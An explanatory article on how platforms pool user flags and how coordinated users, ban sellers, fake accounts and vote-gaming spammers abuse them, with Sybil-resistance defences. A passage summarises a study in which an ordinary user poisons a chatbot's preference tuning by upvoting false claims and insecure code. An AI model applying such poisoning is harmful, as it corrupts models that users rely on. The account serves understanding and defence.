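# Crowdsourced flagging under attack from coordinated users and generative AI

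## How a flag becomes a decision

Crowdsourced flagging lets the users of an online platform report material that breaks its rules or does harm. Almost every site that carries posts, videos or messages from the public has a button for this, usually labelled "report" or marked with a small flag. Each report is a flag, and the person or account that sends it is a flagger. Related systems ask users to vote on posts, or to score notes and reviews written by other users. People who do this are raters.

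Platforms rely on users' unpaid flagging mainly because of volume. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, cite YouTube's figure of more than 100 hours of new video a minute and argue that a site of that size may have little choice. They add that platforms also have a less practical motive, because flags let them present contentious removals as the wish of their community. That justification holds only if the flags come from the community and mean what they appear to mean.

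### From the button to the appeal

To report a video on YouTube, a viewer opens a menu, taps "Report" and picks a reason from a list that includes sexual content, hateful or abusive content and the promotion of terrorism. Other users cannot see who sent the flag. The flag then joins a queue. According to Crawford and Gillespie, the chosen category affects how soon it is reviewed: reviewers look immediately at anything flagged as sexual content involving minors, because platforms have strict legal duties there, while a complaint about drug use can wait. YouTube also prioritizes flags from trained non-profit groups and government agencies, because these lead to action more often than flags from ordinary users.

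A person then checks the video against the whole rulebook, not only the reason the flagger picked. A flag can therefore succeed even if the flagger chose the wrong category or acted out of spite, as long as the video breaks some rule. Software decides alone in a narrower set of cases, mainly spam and re-uploads of videos that reviewers have already judged. At most sites, Crawford and Gillespie write, a first reviewer who cannot decide passes the item to a content policy team, which may keep something that many people have flagged. YouTube's team did so with the 2009 video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during street protests. The video broke the rules on violence, but the team thought it too newsworthy to remove.

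Removal is one possible result. YouTube's reviewers can also restrict a video to signed-in adults, turn off its comments and sharing, or lock it as private. Meta's *Taking action* groups the company's measures on Facebook and Instagram into removing content, reducing its distribution, and adding a warning or context. The penalty on the account often harms the uploader more than the action against the content. YouTube gives a warning for the first violation and a strike for the next. One strike blocks new posts for a week, a second blocks them for two weeks, and three within 90 days end the channel, so a few wrong decisions can erase years of work.

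The creator can appeal only after the removal, and the appeal leads to a second review and a final decision. Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,067 British adults in January 2023 for *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*, and 26% had lost at least one piece of content to a platform's moderation. About 48% of those people appealed, and 30% of those who appealed got an answer they found satisfactory.

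Platforms often tell flaggers less than they tell the people who are flagged. Facebook has a dashboard where flaggers can follow each complaint, while YouTube thanks them and leaves them to look up the result in a report history. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who flag content and found large gaps in their understanding of how platforms evaluate flags. The interviewees flagged anyway, largely because they believed the platform would stay clean if everyone did.

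### Four ways to pool flags

A video may attract one flag or ten thousand, and platforms differ a good deal in how they add them up.

Any flag on YouTube can start a review, but reviewers decide the outcome regardless of how many flags they receive. Once they have found no violation, YouTube tells its users, "no amount of reporting will change that". A crowd of flaggers can still use up the time reviewers have to judge flags. YouTube received more than 30 million flags from people in the last three months of 2017, roughly 330,000 a day.

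Where moderators cannot get to every flag quickly, software can act first by hiding an item once its flags reach a set number, called a flag threshold. On the World of Warcraft forums, according to Blizzard's *Mass flagging abuse*, a post that draws enough reports disappears while moderators review it. Stack Overflow's *What if I see someone doing something bad?* describes a harsher version, in which enough spam or offensive flags delete a post "without moderator intervention". The threshold has been six on most sites in the Stack Exchange network, to which Stack Overflow belongs. In December 2016 it dropped to three on two sites with a lot of spam.

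Discourse, forum software used by many online communities, scores each flag instead of counting them all equally, and hides a post when the total passes a limit. A flag scores higher if it comes from a user with a higher trust level, the program's rank for established members, or from one whose earlier flags were accurate. To judge accuracy, the software records whether moderators agreed with, disagreed with or ignored each of a user's last 100 flags, according to Discourse's *Managing user reputation and flag priorities*. The user's resulting influence, called a reputation weight, can be large. At the default settings, one spam flag from a user at trust level 3 hides a post by a user at level 0. Likes do not offset flags, but the post's author can restore it once by editing it.

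Community Notes is a system on X that other platforms have since copied. Users write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate each note for helpfulness. A note appears to the general public only if raters who usually disagree with one another support it. This principle is called bridging, and X applies it through a statistical model of past ratings. It is meant to stop a large but one-sided crowd from pushing a note through by numbers. A published note appears beside the post but does not remove it. Meta has a similar system in the United States.

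### Two errors and the threshold between them

Any of these rules can leave harmful content up or take innocent content down. (For Community Notes, the equivalent errors are a missing correction and a misleading one.) Lowering a threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. Discourse lets administrators adjust this tradeoff through a setting called "hide post sensitivity", and suggests "High" if they trust their users a great deal and "Low" if they would rather let questionable posts stay visible longer.

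*Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) reports five experiments, each with a little over 300 Americans. Participants read 48 mock comments under a news story, half abusive and half mildly critical, and clicked a flag icon on those they would report in daily life. Across the experiments, they flagged 47% to 60% of the abusive comments and 1% to 4% of the critical ones.

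Take the rates from the first experiment, 47.1% and 1.3%, and suppose that ten people read each comment and decide independently. If each of n readers flags with probability p, the chance of at least k flags is the sum of C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n. The results for three thresholds are these:

| Flags needed to hide a comment | Abusive comments left up | Mild criticism hidden |
|---|---|---|
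| 1 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 69% | practically none |

The calculation that makes a threshold of three look good assumes a fixed audience of ten. If 1,000 people read a mildly critical comment and 1.3% of them flag it, it collects 13 flags and crosses every threshold in the table, so a fixed threshold puts widely read comments at a disadvantage. Participants in the experiments were told to look for offensive comments; people scrolling through a feed probably flag far less of everything. The calculation also assumes that readers decide independently, which is not true in a coordinated attack. At a threshold of three, three people who agree beforehand can hide any comment, however harmless.

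Honest flaggers are not fully independent either. Enock and colleagues found that participants flagged more abuse when it targeted their own side. In one of the two experiments on abortion, they flagged 65.4% of the abuse aimed at women who shared their view and 53.7% of the same abuse aimed at women who did not. The pattern varied by topic, and in the experiment on party politics only Republicans showed it. Still, an audience that leans one way can skew the number of flags without coordinating.

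### How many people flag, and how often they are right

In the survey by Bright and colleagues, 86% of adults knew they could report content, and around 60% of those, or about half of all adults, had done so at least once. That does not show how often people flag the harmful content they see. An earlier survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which Enock and colleagues also cite, found that only 20% of users had reported the last harmful thing they came across. Ofcom's *Online Nations Report 2025* (2025) gives a higher figure: 35% of adults who had met something potentially harmful in the previous four weeks said they had reported or flagged it. Among 11- to 17-year-olds who had seen or heard harmful content, only 11% reported it, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025).

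Disappointment may explain some of the reluctance to report. When Ofcom asked adults who had reported something, a third knew the outcome and 19% said the platform had removed the content. Among adults who had taken no action, 21% thought acting would make no difference. In the survey by Bright and colleagues, only 18% of people who had used reporting tools were always satisfied with the result, compared with more than 60% for blocking, which does not depend on anyone else's decision.

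It is harder to establish whether flags are right, because someone has to check them. At Yahoo Answers, a site where users answered one another's questions, human inspectors verified reported items before deleting them. In *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015) studied 10 million of these reports from 2012 and 2013. For each user, they compared the number of flags filed with the number that inspectors upheld. The two correlated at 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. The researchers concluded that users generally weren't exploiting the flag button, even though Yahoo set no limit on the number of reports and no penalty for wrong ones.

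However, the correlation would have been a perfect 1 even if inspectors had upheld exactly half of each user's flags, so it doesn't measure the share of flags that were correct. The Yahoo figures are good evidence against there being a large group of prolific flaggers whose reports inspectors mostly rejected, but much weaker evidence about how often an ordinary flag was right.

Flags were a less reliable guide to users than to posts. Yahoo suspended only about half of the 1% of users with the most flags, and 40% of the users it suspended had never received one. Part of the problem is that people who post a lot collect a lot of flags. Kayes and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to predict each user's upheld flags from their number of posts, then scored users by how far their actual count exceeded the prediction. Yahoo had suspended about 64% of the top 1% on this score.

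Figures from live platforms are hard to interpret in the same way. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026), a transparency page on the social app's service in Saudi Arabia, lists 675,077 user reports of discrimination and violence in the second half of 2025 and 475,876 enforcement actions. The number of actions is 70% of the number of reports, but this may not be the share of reports that succeeded, because several users can flag the same post, and one post can lead to the removal of both the post and its author's account.

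### What a flag leaves out

Crawford and Gillespie call flags "a thin form of communication". When they wrote their essay, the video app Vine had only a "report a post" option, with no place to give a reason. YouTube had menus, a field for the time in the video when the problem started, and a 500-character text box. Even on YouTube, users had little room to say how serious the problem was or to dispute the rule itself, and no way to mark something as troubling but worth keeping.

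A flag also doesn't record the flagger's motive. People flag as a prank between friends, to hurt a competitor or to continue a quarrel that began elsewhere, and Crawford and Gillespie note that it is often impossible to tell these apart. It is also unclear why other viewers did not flag. They may approve, not care, not know about the button, or take offence but still think the item should stay. When several Facebook users flagged a still of two men kissing, from the British soap opera EastEnders, as graphic sexual content, Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised after a public controversy. Facebook could see the category and the number of flags, but could not tell from them whether the flaggers believed the category or simply disliked the picture.

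### What an attacker can make cheaply

A false flag is a report whose sender knows, or does not care, that the target broke no rule. Brigading is real users acting together, often from another community, to swing votes, ratings or reports. In a Sybil attack, one operator gains influence by posing as many separate users, whose accounts are called Sybil accounts. These can occur together or separately; brigaders, for instance, may sincerely believe that their target deserves removal. A Sybil attack can take little effort. The World of Warcraft forums treat each game character as a separate account, so one player with several characters can flag the same post several times. Blizzard's staff can see this in the review queue and suspend players for it.

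An attacker can exploit this process with extra content, accounts or reports. Extra content, including altered copies of an item that moderators have already removed, needs fresh flags and takes up review capacity. Extra accounts push a flag count over its threshold, and their flags gain reputation weight if the accounts first build a good record. Extra reports lengthen the queue in front of honest ones, and a well-worded complaint may also sway the reviewer. Generative AI makes all three easier to produce, since the same model can write the post, fill in the account's profile and word the complaint.

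## Mass reporting, brigading and false clearances

Mass reporting means aiming many coordinated or automated flags at one target to get it removed. In principle, it should fail wherever people check flagged items against the rules. TikTok argued this in 2021, telling worried users that a large number of reports neither removes a video automatically nor makes its removal more likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’*. Many users, some with millions of followers, replied that they had lost posts and accounts to mass reporting for unfair or invented reasons.

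### Why volume works

If software hides a post once it gets a set number of flags, an attacker only needs to send that many. Mass flagging can also work against human reviewers, because they make mistakes. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 2% of the harmless videos they look at, and someone flags all 200 videos on a harmless YouTube channel. On average the reviewers will remove four, enough for a warning and three strikes, and YouTube terminates a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least four is 57%. The 2% is made up, and real reviewers may do better, but an attacker can still expect more wrongful removals by flagging more videos. A flood of flags also leaves reviewers less time for each item, which probably raises the error rate. Flagging one video 200 times achieves much less, provided the first decision stands.

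Attackers can improve their odds by choosing what to flag. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Social Media Futures* (2021), groups that mass-report people search their targets' histories for old or humorous posts likely to trigger a penalty. Some of those posts may break a rule, in which case the flags are accurate, but the target still faces much closer policing than anyone else.

A successful appeal may come too late to help. Allen Polyakov, a gamer with a following on TikTok, told the Los Angeles Times that the platform took down videos of him playing Fortnite after people flagged them for nudity or sexual activity. He won most of his appeals, but the videos had been down for 48 to 72 hours, and by then the trend they belonged to had often passed. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, interviewed creators who had been mass reported and found that they had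 few sources of help afterwards. Mass reporting can also restrict their access to the platform's own support.

### Silencing government critics

In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that was trying to get critics of the government thrown off Facebook. The operators filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets, according to Gleicher in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*. They relied mainly on authentic accounts and duplicates of them. Many also kept fake accounts, changed the name and gender on them to match the target's, and then reported the real person as the impostor. Impersonation was among their most common claims, according to passages of Meta's full report reproduced in the DISARM Foundation's *Incident I00082*. The Vietnamese government, however, said that the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements,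 according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*.

Human review protects against false reports mainly because a reviewer can check the content, for example by watching a video to see that it contains no nudity. This does not work for false impersonation complaints, because nothing in a profile's posts proves who owns it and a careful copy looks much like the original.

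A year later Meta removed a larger network in Bolivia and linked it to the government and the ruling party. The network had 1,041 Facebook accounts, 450 Pages, 14 Groups and 130 Instagram accounts. Nimmo, Franklin and colleagues (2023), in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*, call it a "blended operation" because its fake accounts ran Pages posing as independent news outlets, and some of them also filed large numbers of false reports against real news organisations and members of the opposition.

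These figures measure effort, not how many targets lost their accounts. In the same quarter, Meta removed a network linked to the Cuban government that had urged people to report its critics, and Nimmo and colleagues write that those calls failed.

### Bans for sale

Bans were also for sale. VICE found that a seller on one underground forum charged $60 to have an Instagram account shut down, and that prices on another ran from €5 to €30 depending on the number of followers. The $60 seller claimed a single false impersonation complaint was enough. Other attackers filed false reports of suicide or self-harm. Restoring an account cost far more, with one victim offered help for $3,500 to $4,000. Some of the people offering such help appeared to have links to the attackers. One target, who goes by flanvel, said the two accounts behind the attack and the one offering help followed each other on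 Instagram.

ProPublica investigated a man known as OBN, who wrote that he had made about $300,000 from "banning and unbanning pages". More than half a dozen people, with over 45 million followers between them, said they had lost their accounts, temporarily or permanently, shortly after OBN threatened to report them. One performer put her lost income at $300,000. Another, Tiara Johnson, sued Meta over the loss of her account. Her suit includes a conversation in which OBN says someone paid him $3,000 to ban her. She then paid him the same amount to reverse the ban, but he didn't.

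Sellers of bans have reason to exaggerate, and OBN also hacked accounts and claimed to bribe Meta staff, so false reports may not explain all of his results. Meta's spokesperson told ProPublica that OBN had mostly cheated people by pretending to have such powers, but conceded that he had had short-term success in getting accounts removed by abusing the reporting system. That admission is better evidence than anything OBN posted, because Meta had little to gain from it. Meta removed dozens of accounts linked to OBN. It also sent a cease-and-desist letter to a 20-year-old man in Las Vegas who denied being OBN but whose bank account had received payments meant for him.

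Other groups relied on repeated reports. *The Insta-mafia*, Kayser-Bril's investigation for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, followed a few dozen teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who used simple scripts to report Instagram users. With several accounts, one person could file hundreds of reports in a few clicks. One 16-year-old said that after Instagram suspended a target's account, he claimed it as his own through the company's recovery process, then resold it for $20 to $50.

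A second group, in Pakistan, distributed a browser extension for mass reporting on Facebook for $10 a licence. Its target lists held about 400 names in forty countries, including members of the Ahmadiyya religious minority, atheists, journalists, feminists and LGBTQ+ advocates. Kayser-Bril also surveyed 75 Facebook users in Britain, 21 of whom said the platform had ever blocked or suspended them. The sample was not representative, and a suspension can have many causes, so the survey is weak evidence of how common mass reporting is. Every victim he spoke to described the official appeal as illusory. Those who recovered an account generally did so by reaching an employee.

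Facebook answered that it had invested heavily in detecting coordinated and automated reports. On TikTok, the programmers who wrote the scripts disagreed about whether they worked, and only TikTok has the records that could settle the matter. A 14-year-old who had published one told the Los Angeles Times that it only sped up the removal of videos that broke the rules. Another programmer said his tool could delete harmless videos until TikTok fixed the bug it exploited. Someone who had used such tools said they could take down almost anything that was not hugely popular. Academics who commented on the scripts thought they might have worked when new but would need constant maintenance.

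### Copyright complaints and follower floods in 2026

The ban-and-ransom trade was still running in 2026, mostly through false copyright complaints. Scammers file complaints against an Instagram account until it is suspended, then demand money to withdraw them. *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, 2026), which summarises a BBC investigation, reports that Meta handles much of this process automatically and does not check the complainant's identity before acting. The owner of a history account paid $50 in cryptocurrency because he expected Meta to take weeks, but the scammers immediately attacked him again. *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (The News International, 2026) puts the ransoms at $50 to several hundred dollars, and one victim had more than 1.5 million followers.

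Meta restored the content of the accounts the BBC had identified and added protections it did not specify. In an Indian court, it acknowledged that 13 copyright strikes against a single Instagram user were fraudulent. Each claim had counted as an offence without being verified, in a case that involved no difficult judgement about content.

The same method reached politics in Albania, where protests against a luxury development on a protected coast began in May 2026 and grew into a wider movement. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, a press release from a group that tracks online censorship, reports dozens of removals, restrictions and disabled accounts. Most appear to follow coordinated copyright complaints, sometimes several within minutes. At least one person filing them admitted being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency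 to take down several accounts. The group campaigns for the people affected and describes the coordination as apparent, not proven.

An attack in Serbia may have aimed at the same result without any flags. In late September 2026, during an election campaign, more than 20 Instagram profiles belonging to media outlets, journalists, activists and others suddenly gained large numbers of suspicious followers. Mašina's *Masovni napad botova, više od 20 Instragram profila na udaru* (2026) reports that the magazine, itself a target, gained about 10,000 followers within a few hours and about 5,000 more in twenty minutes the next day. Mašina suspected that the attackers wanted to make the profiles look like cheats so that Instagram would remove them, and it reported that a photojournalist had briefly lost his account after a similar flood. Bursztein (2018), who then led anti-abuse research at Google,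 had warned platforms about this trick in *Attacks against machine learning*, writing that hundreds of fake likes on a photo do not prove that its owner bought them.

### Brigading by real users

Many attacks need no fake accounts. The word "brigading" comes from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run communities, where members of one would agree in private to vote down comments in another. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) measured a related behaviour on Reddit between January 2014 and April 2017. They collected 137,113 posts that linked to a post in another community and examined which of these links had led people to comment there.

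To separate the effect of a link from ordinary traffic, the researchers compared each linked thread with an unlinked one that appeared in the same community at about the same time. Comments by members of the linking community rose 8.8-fold on linked threads and 1.6-fold on the others. They counted any rise above 1.6-fold as a mobilisation and found 22,075. A text classifier labelled 1,809 of these as starting from a hostile post, but that count is approximate because the classifier matched human judgements only 80% of the time.

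Kumar and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the communities that posted links started 74% of the hostile mobilisations. Very active members wrote the posts that set them off, but the people who followed the links and joined in were much less active. Afterwards, members of the targeted communities took part less in their own forums. The study counted comments, and it is unknown how often the same crowds also voted or filed reports. If hostile voting and reporting are as concentrated as hostile commenting, moderators could prevent much of it by watching a small number of communities.

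The researchers also built a model that scores each link as soon as it appears, to warn moderators of likely mobilisations. Given one link that led to a mobilisation and one that did not, it scored the first higher 76% of the time, against 67% for a simpler model. That is accurate enough to help moderators decide which threads to watch, but not to justify penalties, especially since only about 1.3% of all links led to a hostile mobilisation.

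Coordinated groups can also attack ratings. According to Bursztein, a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in the Google and Apple stores in 2017 to bring down its score. This is called review bombing. Its effect depends on how many ratings the target already has. For an app with an average of 4.0, 5,000 one-star ratings would lower the average to about 3.9 if it had 100,000 ratings, but to 1.5 if it had 1,000.

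Platforms find such campaigns harder to forbid than fake accounts. Meta's main policy against covert influence campaigns covers networks in which fake accounts are central, so Meta had to add separate rules for brigading and mass reporting, which it introduced with the Vietnamese case. Under the brigading rule, it removed a network in Italy and France that had flooded doctors, journalists and elected officials with hostile comments. The network belonged to an anti-vaccination movement called V_V and used authentic, duplicate and fake accounts. Meta did not ban all V_V content, presumably because many people who share the movement's views had not harassed anyone.

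Any rule against organised flagging risks catching volunteers who work together to report real abuse. Meta's mass-reporting rule avoids this by covering only people who work together to get something "incorrectly taken down". However, Meta must then establish that the flags were wrong before it can punish anyone for sending them, and a flood of flags makes that difficult to judge.

Brigades are also hard to detect. The Tony Blair Institute points out that their accounts often carry real names and photographs, and that the planning happens in a private chat or on another platform. On the targeted platform, the result looks much like the reaction when a celebrity says something outrageous. More data from the platform doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) used all 743 million comments posted on Reddit in 2016 and still had to deal with vague group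 membership, people with several accounts, and sanctions that communities may have imposed for unrelated reasons.

### Votes that protect harmful content

An attacker can also use the crowd's vote to keep harmful material in circulation. Webmail services let users mark a message as spam or, if the filter has caught it by mistake, as "not spam". Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, describe a vote gaming attack in which spammers used bots to control large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts, sent them spam, and had them vote that it was legitimate. The filter then learned to trust the computers that had sent the spam, so they could keep sending it for longer.

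Hijacked accounts are well suited to this because each belongs to a real person and may have years of normal use. The researchers worked with four months of votes from a large webmail provider and developed a method that groups accounts by how they vote. It identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%, and was almost ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods designed to find accounts that send spam. At that rate, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would still wrongly suspect 170,000 of them, so ignoring a suspicious account's votes is safer than closing the account.

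Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", and he counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These false clearances are probably harder to notice than false flags, because a creator who loses an account complains, while someone who receives one more spam message just deletes it.

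### When flags become training data

Gmail's attackers wanted to influence how the spam filter treated other messages as well as the ones they voted on. A spam filter learns from examples that users have labelled and applies what it learns to messages that nobody has reported. A false label can therefore affect decisions about new messages, even after the platform has closed the account that submitted it, unless someone removes the label and retrains the filter.

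For example, suppose a simplified filter scores a type of message by the share of user labels that call it spam. If 1,000 honest users send one label each and 900 of them say "spam", the score is 90%. If 20 hostile accounts then send 100 "not spam" labels each, the score falls to 900 out of 3,000, or 30%, although the attackers make up only about 2% of the users.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional one. With a limit of five labels per account, the same attack would bring the score down only to 82%. The limit makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, since the attackers could bring the score down to 30% again by using 400 accounts.

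He also suggests comparing each new version of a filter with the old one on the same traffic, and refusing to launch a version that fails on a fixed set of carefully checked examples. These tests can catch a broad decline in quality, but they may miss a narrow change if nobody thought to include an example of it.

Chatbots have a similar weakness. Many show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and developers may use the votes for preference tuning, a stage of training that makes well-rated answers more likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant a false claim this way. The attacker could only prompt the model and vote on its answers, but succeeded by getting it to produce the false claim some of the time and upvoting those answers.

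In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small open model on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them from the attacker. One false claim concerned an animal that does not exist. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. The model also learned to write insecure code, using a known unsafe setting in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks.

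Adding honest votes did little to dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest votes mostly concern other subjects and so do not counteract the planted claim. Flags on posts work in much the same way, since even a million honest reports about other videos do not protect the one an attacker has targeted. General knowledge tests would not have revealed the problem, because the model's scores on them barely changed.

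The results were much weaker when the model had to answer factual questions in its own words. In most of those tests it reverted to what it had learned before the attack. When the researchers raised the attacker's share to half of 10,000 examples, the model repeated the planted material in 16% of its answers. A second training method also reduced the effect, to 11% on multiple-choice questions. The experiments were all offline, on models with seven billion parameters, and commercial developers may filter their users' votes before training on them. A limit on each user's votes would probably stop an attacker with a single account, since even the smallest successful attack needed about a hundred examples.

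### Direct defences and their limits

Platforms can count all flags from linked accounts as one. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes a system that finds accounts controlled by the same botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one criminal's command. The system worked in tests on a webmail service and four social networks. Grouping accounts this way works against one person with many accounts, but not against a brigade, whose members are different people. It could also discount honest flaggers who share a connection, such as students in one dormitory.

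Rate limits restrict how many flags an account can send in a given time, but attackers adapt to them easily. VICE found a free script that reported Instagram accounts and stopped after about 40 reports to avoid hitting the platform's limit. An attacker who wants more reports needs more accounts, and Bursztein considers the widespread use of rate limits a major reason for the busy black market in accounts.

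A sudden burst of activity is a useful warning sign. Mašina reports that analysts working with the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, on the follower flood found hundreds of accounts following several of the same profiles within the same minute, more often than chance would allow. The analysts took this as evidence of coordination, but not as proof that the accounts were fake.

Automatic penalties for bursts can backfire. In October 2026 Instagram's protections took down the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, although there had been no mass reporting. Organisers could not get in for over an hour. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), Meta's engineers traced the error to an AI tool that was only reading material on the site. It had gone through profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid surges that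 a Meta spokesman said "resembled automated bot traffic" (Torff, 2026, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*). Platforms can use bursts more safely if they slow the flags down or send them to an experienced reviewer, and leave the target alone until someone has looked.

The most direct protection is to review an item before removing it. More generally, Bursztein argues that user feedback should never lead straight to a penalty, and that a platform should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence. This would have stopped the copyright scams before an unverified complaint became a strike. But it uses up review capacity, and harmful material stays visible while it waits. Even a short wait may be unacceptable for a threat of violence or sexual material involving a child. A disputed copyright claim against an established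 account can usually wait a day, which would give the account owner time to respond. According to Bradbury, Meta has announced no general change to its practice of suspending first and checking later. The Delhi High Court is now examining whether platforms may legally suspend whole accounts over copyright complaints.

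## Fake accounts, their price and the defences against them

A platform that hides a post after six flags assumes that the flags come from six people, but it can count only accounts. How well the rule works therefore depends on how much each additional account costs.

### Why accounts cannot vouch for one another

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer in a network can tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different operators. He had file-sharing networks in mind, but the same problem arises wherever a system counts votes or flags. If no authority certifies identities, the computer can test each newcomer itself or accept those that existing members vouch for, but Douceur proved that both methods fail under realistic conditions.

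A test has to require something that one operator cannot supply many times over, such as computing work. Suppose each newcomer must solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary phone busy for one minute. An operator whose server is as powerful as 500 phones can solve 500 puzzles in that minute and register 500 accounts. This limit holds only if all newcomers take the test at the same time. If they can take it whenever they like, someone with a single phone can register any number of accounts, one after another. Most sign-up checks on the web have this weakness, because no platform can make all its users register in the same minute.

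Fake accounts can still get in under a vouching system. If three existing members must vouch for each newcomer, an operator who gets three accounts in can use them to vouch for any number of others. Honest members can also vouch for fakes unknowingly. If 900 honest members test newcomers at different times, an operator with one phone can present a different identity to each of 300 groups of three. Each group vouches for the identity it tested, so the operator gets 300 accounts.

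Douceur concluded that a network without an authority is safe from fake accounts only if its members have nearly equal resources, they test everyone at once, and the number of members who must vouch for an account exceeds the number of dishonest members. He thought no large system could meet these conditions.

A company like Meta has authority over its accounts but doesn't know which people are behind them, so it relies on others who might, such as phone companies. Douceur warned that systems often depend on an outside authority in this way without their designers realising it, and that an unrelated change elsewhere can then remove their protection. His example was a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, which would have weakened systems that treated an address as an identity. A phone number is similarly weak evidence of a person, because a business can buy thousands.

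### The cost to honest newcomers

Platforms that can't prevent fake accounts can still distrust new ones. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates the loss this distrust causes. In its model, strangers meet in pairs over repeated rounds, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing.

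If names are permanent, players can welcome newcomers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. Everyone then does best by cooperating, provided players stay for at least two rounds on average. If names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and cheat again, earning 2 points a round instead of 1, so cooperation breaks down. Friedman and Resnick proved that once a few players are malicious, or make occasional mistakes, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than what they call paying dues, in which newcomers accept bad treatment until they have built up a record.

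Discourse's trust levels restrict what new accounts can do, which disadvantages honest newcomers. Someone who joins a forum because its members are harassing her has the least influence when she most needs it. Restrictions on new accounts also deter attackers less than they seem to, because an attacker can register thousands of accounts and let them age before using them.

### What a trusted starting point changes

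Another approach is to judge accounts by who trusts them. Suppose there are four users: Ann, Ben, Cara and an attacker, Mal. Ann trusts Ben and Mal, Cara trusts Ben, and Ben trusts Cara. If each account scores one point for every user who trusts it, Ben has the highest score, with two points.

Mal now registers four more accounts and links them to each other in the same pattern. The network consists of two identical halves, so any rule that uses only the pattern of links must give the fake Ben the same score as the real one. Mal can make more copies to get as many top-scoring accounts as he likes. Such a rule is called symmetric, which Traupman explains as meaning that relabelling the accounts does not change their scores. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that symmetric rules cannot resist Sybil attacks and set out conditions under which asymmetric rules can.

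An asymmetric rule starts from an account that the platform already trusts. Suppose Ann is a moderator, and the platform measures how strongly each account is connected to her. Nobody in the real half trusts anyone in the copied half, so every copied account scores zero. Mal can gain a score only through the link from Ann to his own account.

One such measure, maximum flow, treats each link as a pipe that can carry one unit. An account's score is the amount that can flow to it from Ann. If Mal attaches 1,000 fakes to his own account, any flow to them must pass through the pipe from Ann to Mal, so none of them can score more than 1, Mal's own score.

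*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that maximum flow meets Cheng and Friedman's standard because no fake outranks its creator, but that the standard doesn't limit the fakes' combined score. Mal's 1,000 fakes can each score 1, for a total of 1,000. A flag threshold adds up the weight of many accounts, so it is vulnerable to this attack.

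*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that closes the gap by sending all the votes on an item through the pipes at once. Mal's pipe then carries one vote in total, however many accounts he has behind it. But the same limit applies to honest users. Ann has only two links, so she could collect only two votes from the whole network. SumUp therefore widens the pipes near the trusted account until there is room for roughly the expected number of honest votes, and leaves distant pipes at one vote each.

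Tran and colleagues tested SumUp by simulating attacks on copies of real social networks, such as YouTube and Flickr, with 100 links added from honest users to an attacker. SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes and accepted about one bogus vote for each added link. It did much worse when the attacker was close to the trusted account. In one test, where one of that account's four links led to the attacker, 400 honest users voted and SumUp accepted 800 bogus votes. After the trusted user marked those votes as bogus, the number fell to 97 on the next item.

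The researchers also replayed old votes from Digg, a site where users voted news articles onto the front page. They used the account of Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the trusted account. For about 800 front-page articles, SumUp accepted fewer than half of the votes cast before promotion. The researchers checked 30 of these articles by hand and found signs of manipulation in 15, most often an unusual number of voters who had registered the day the article was submitted. On five articles, one voter was linked to about 30 accounts with similar names that all appeared that day. Nobody knows for certain which votes were fake, so the replay is a good way to find suspicious articles but cannot show how many attacks SumUp would have missed.

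### Finding fakes through their friendships

SumUp limits the damage from fake accounts without identifying them. SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank use friendships to decide which accounts are fake. They assume that an attacker can create any number of accounts and connect them to each other, but can persuade only a few real users to befriend them. Researchers call a link between a real user and a fake account an attack edge.

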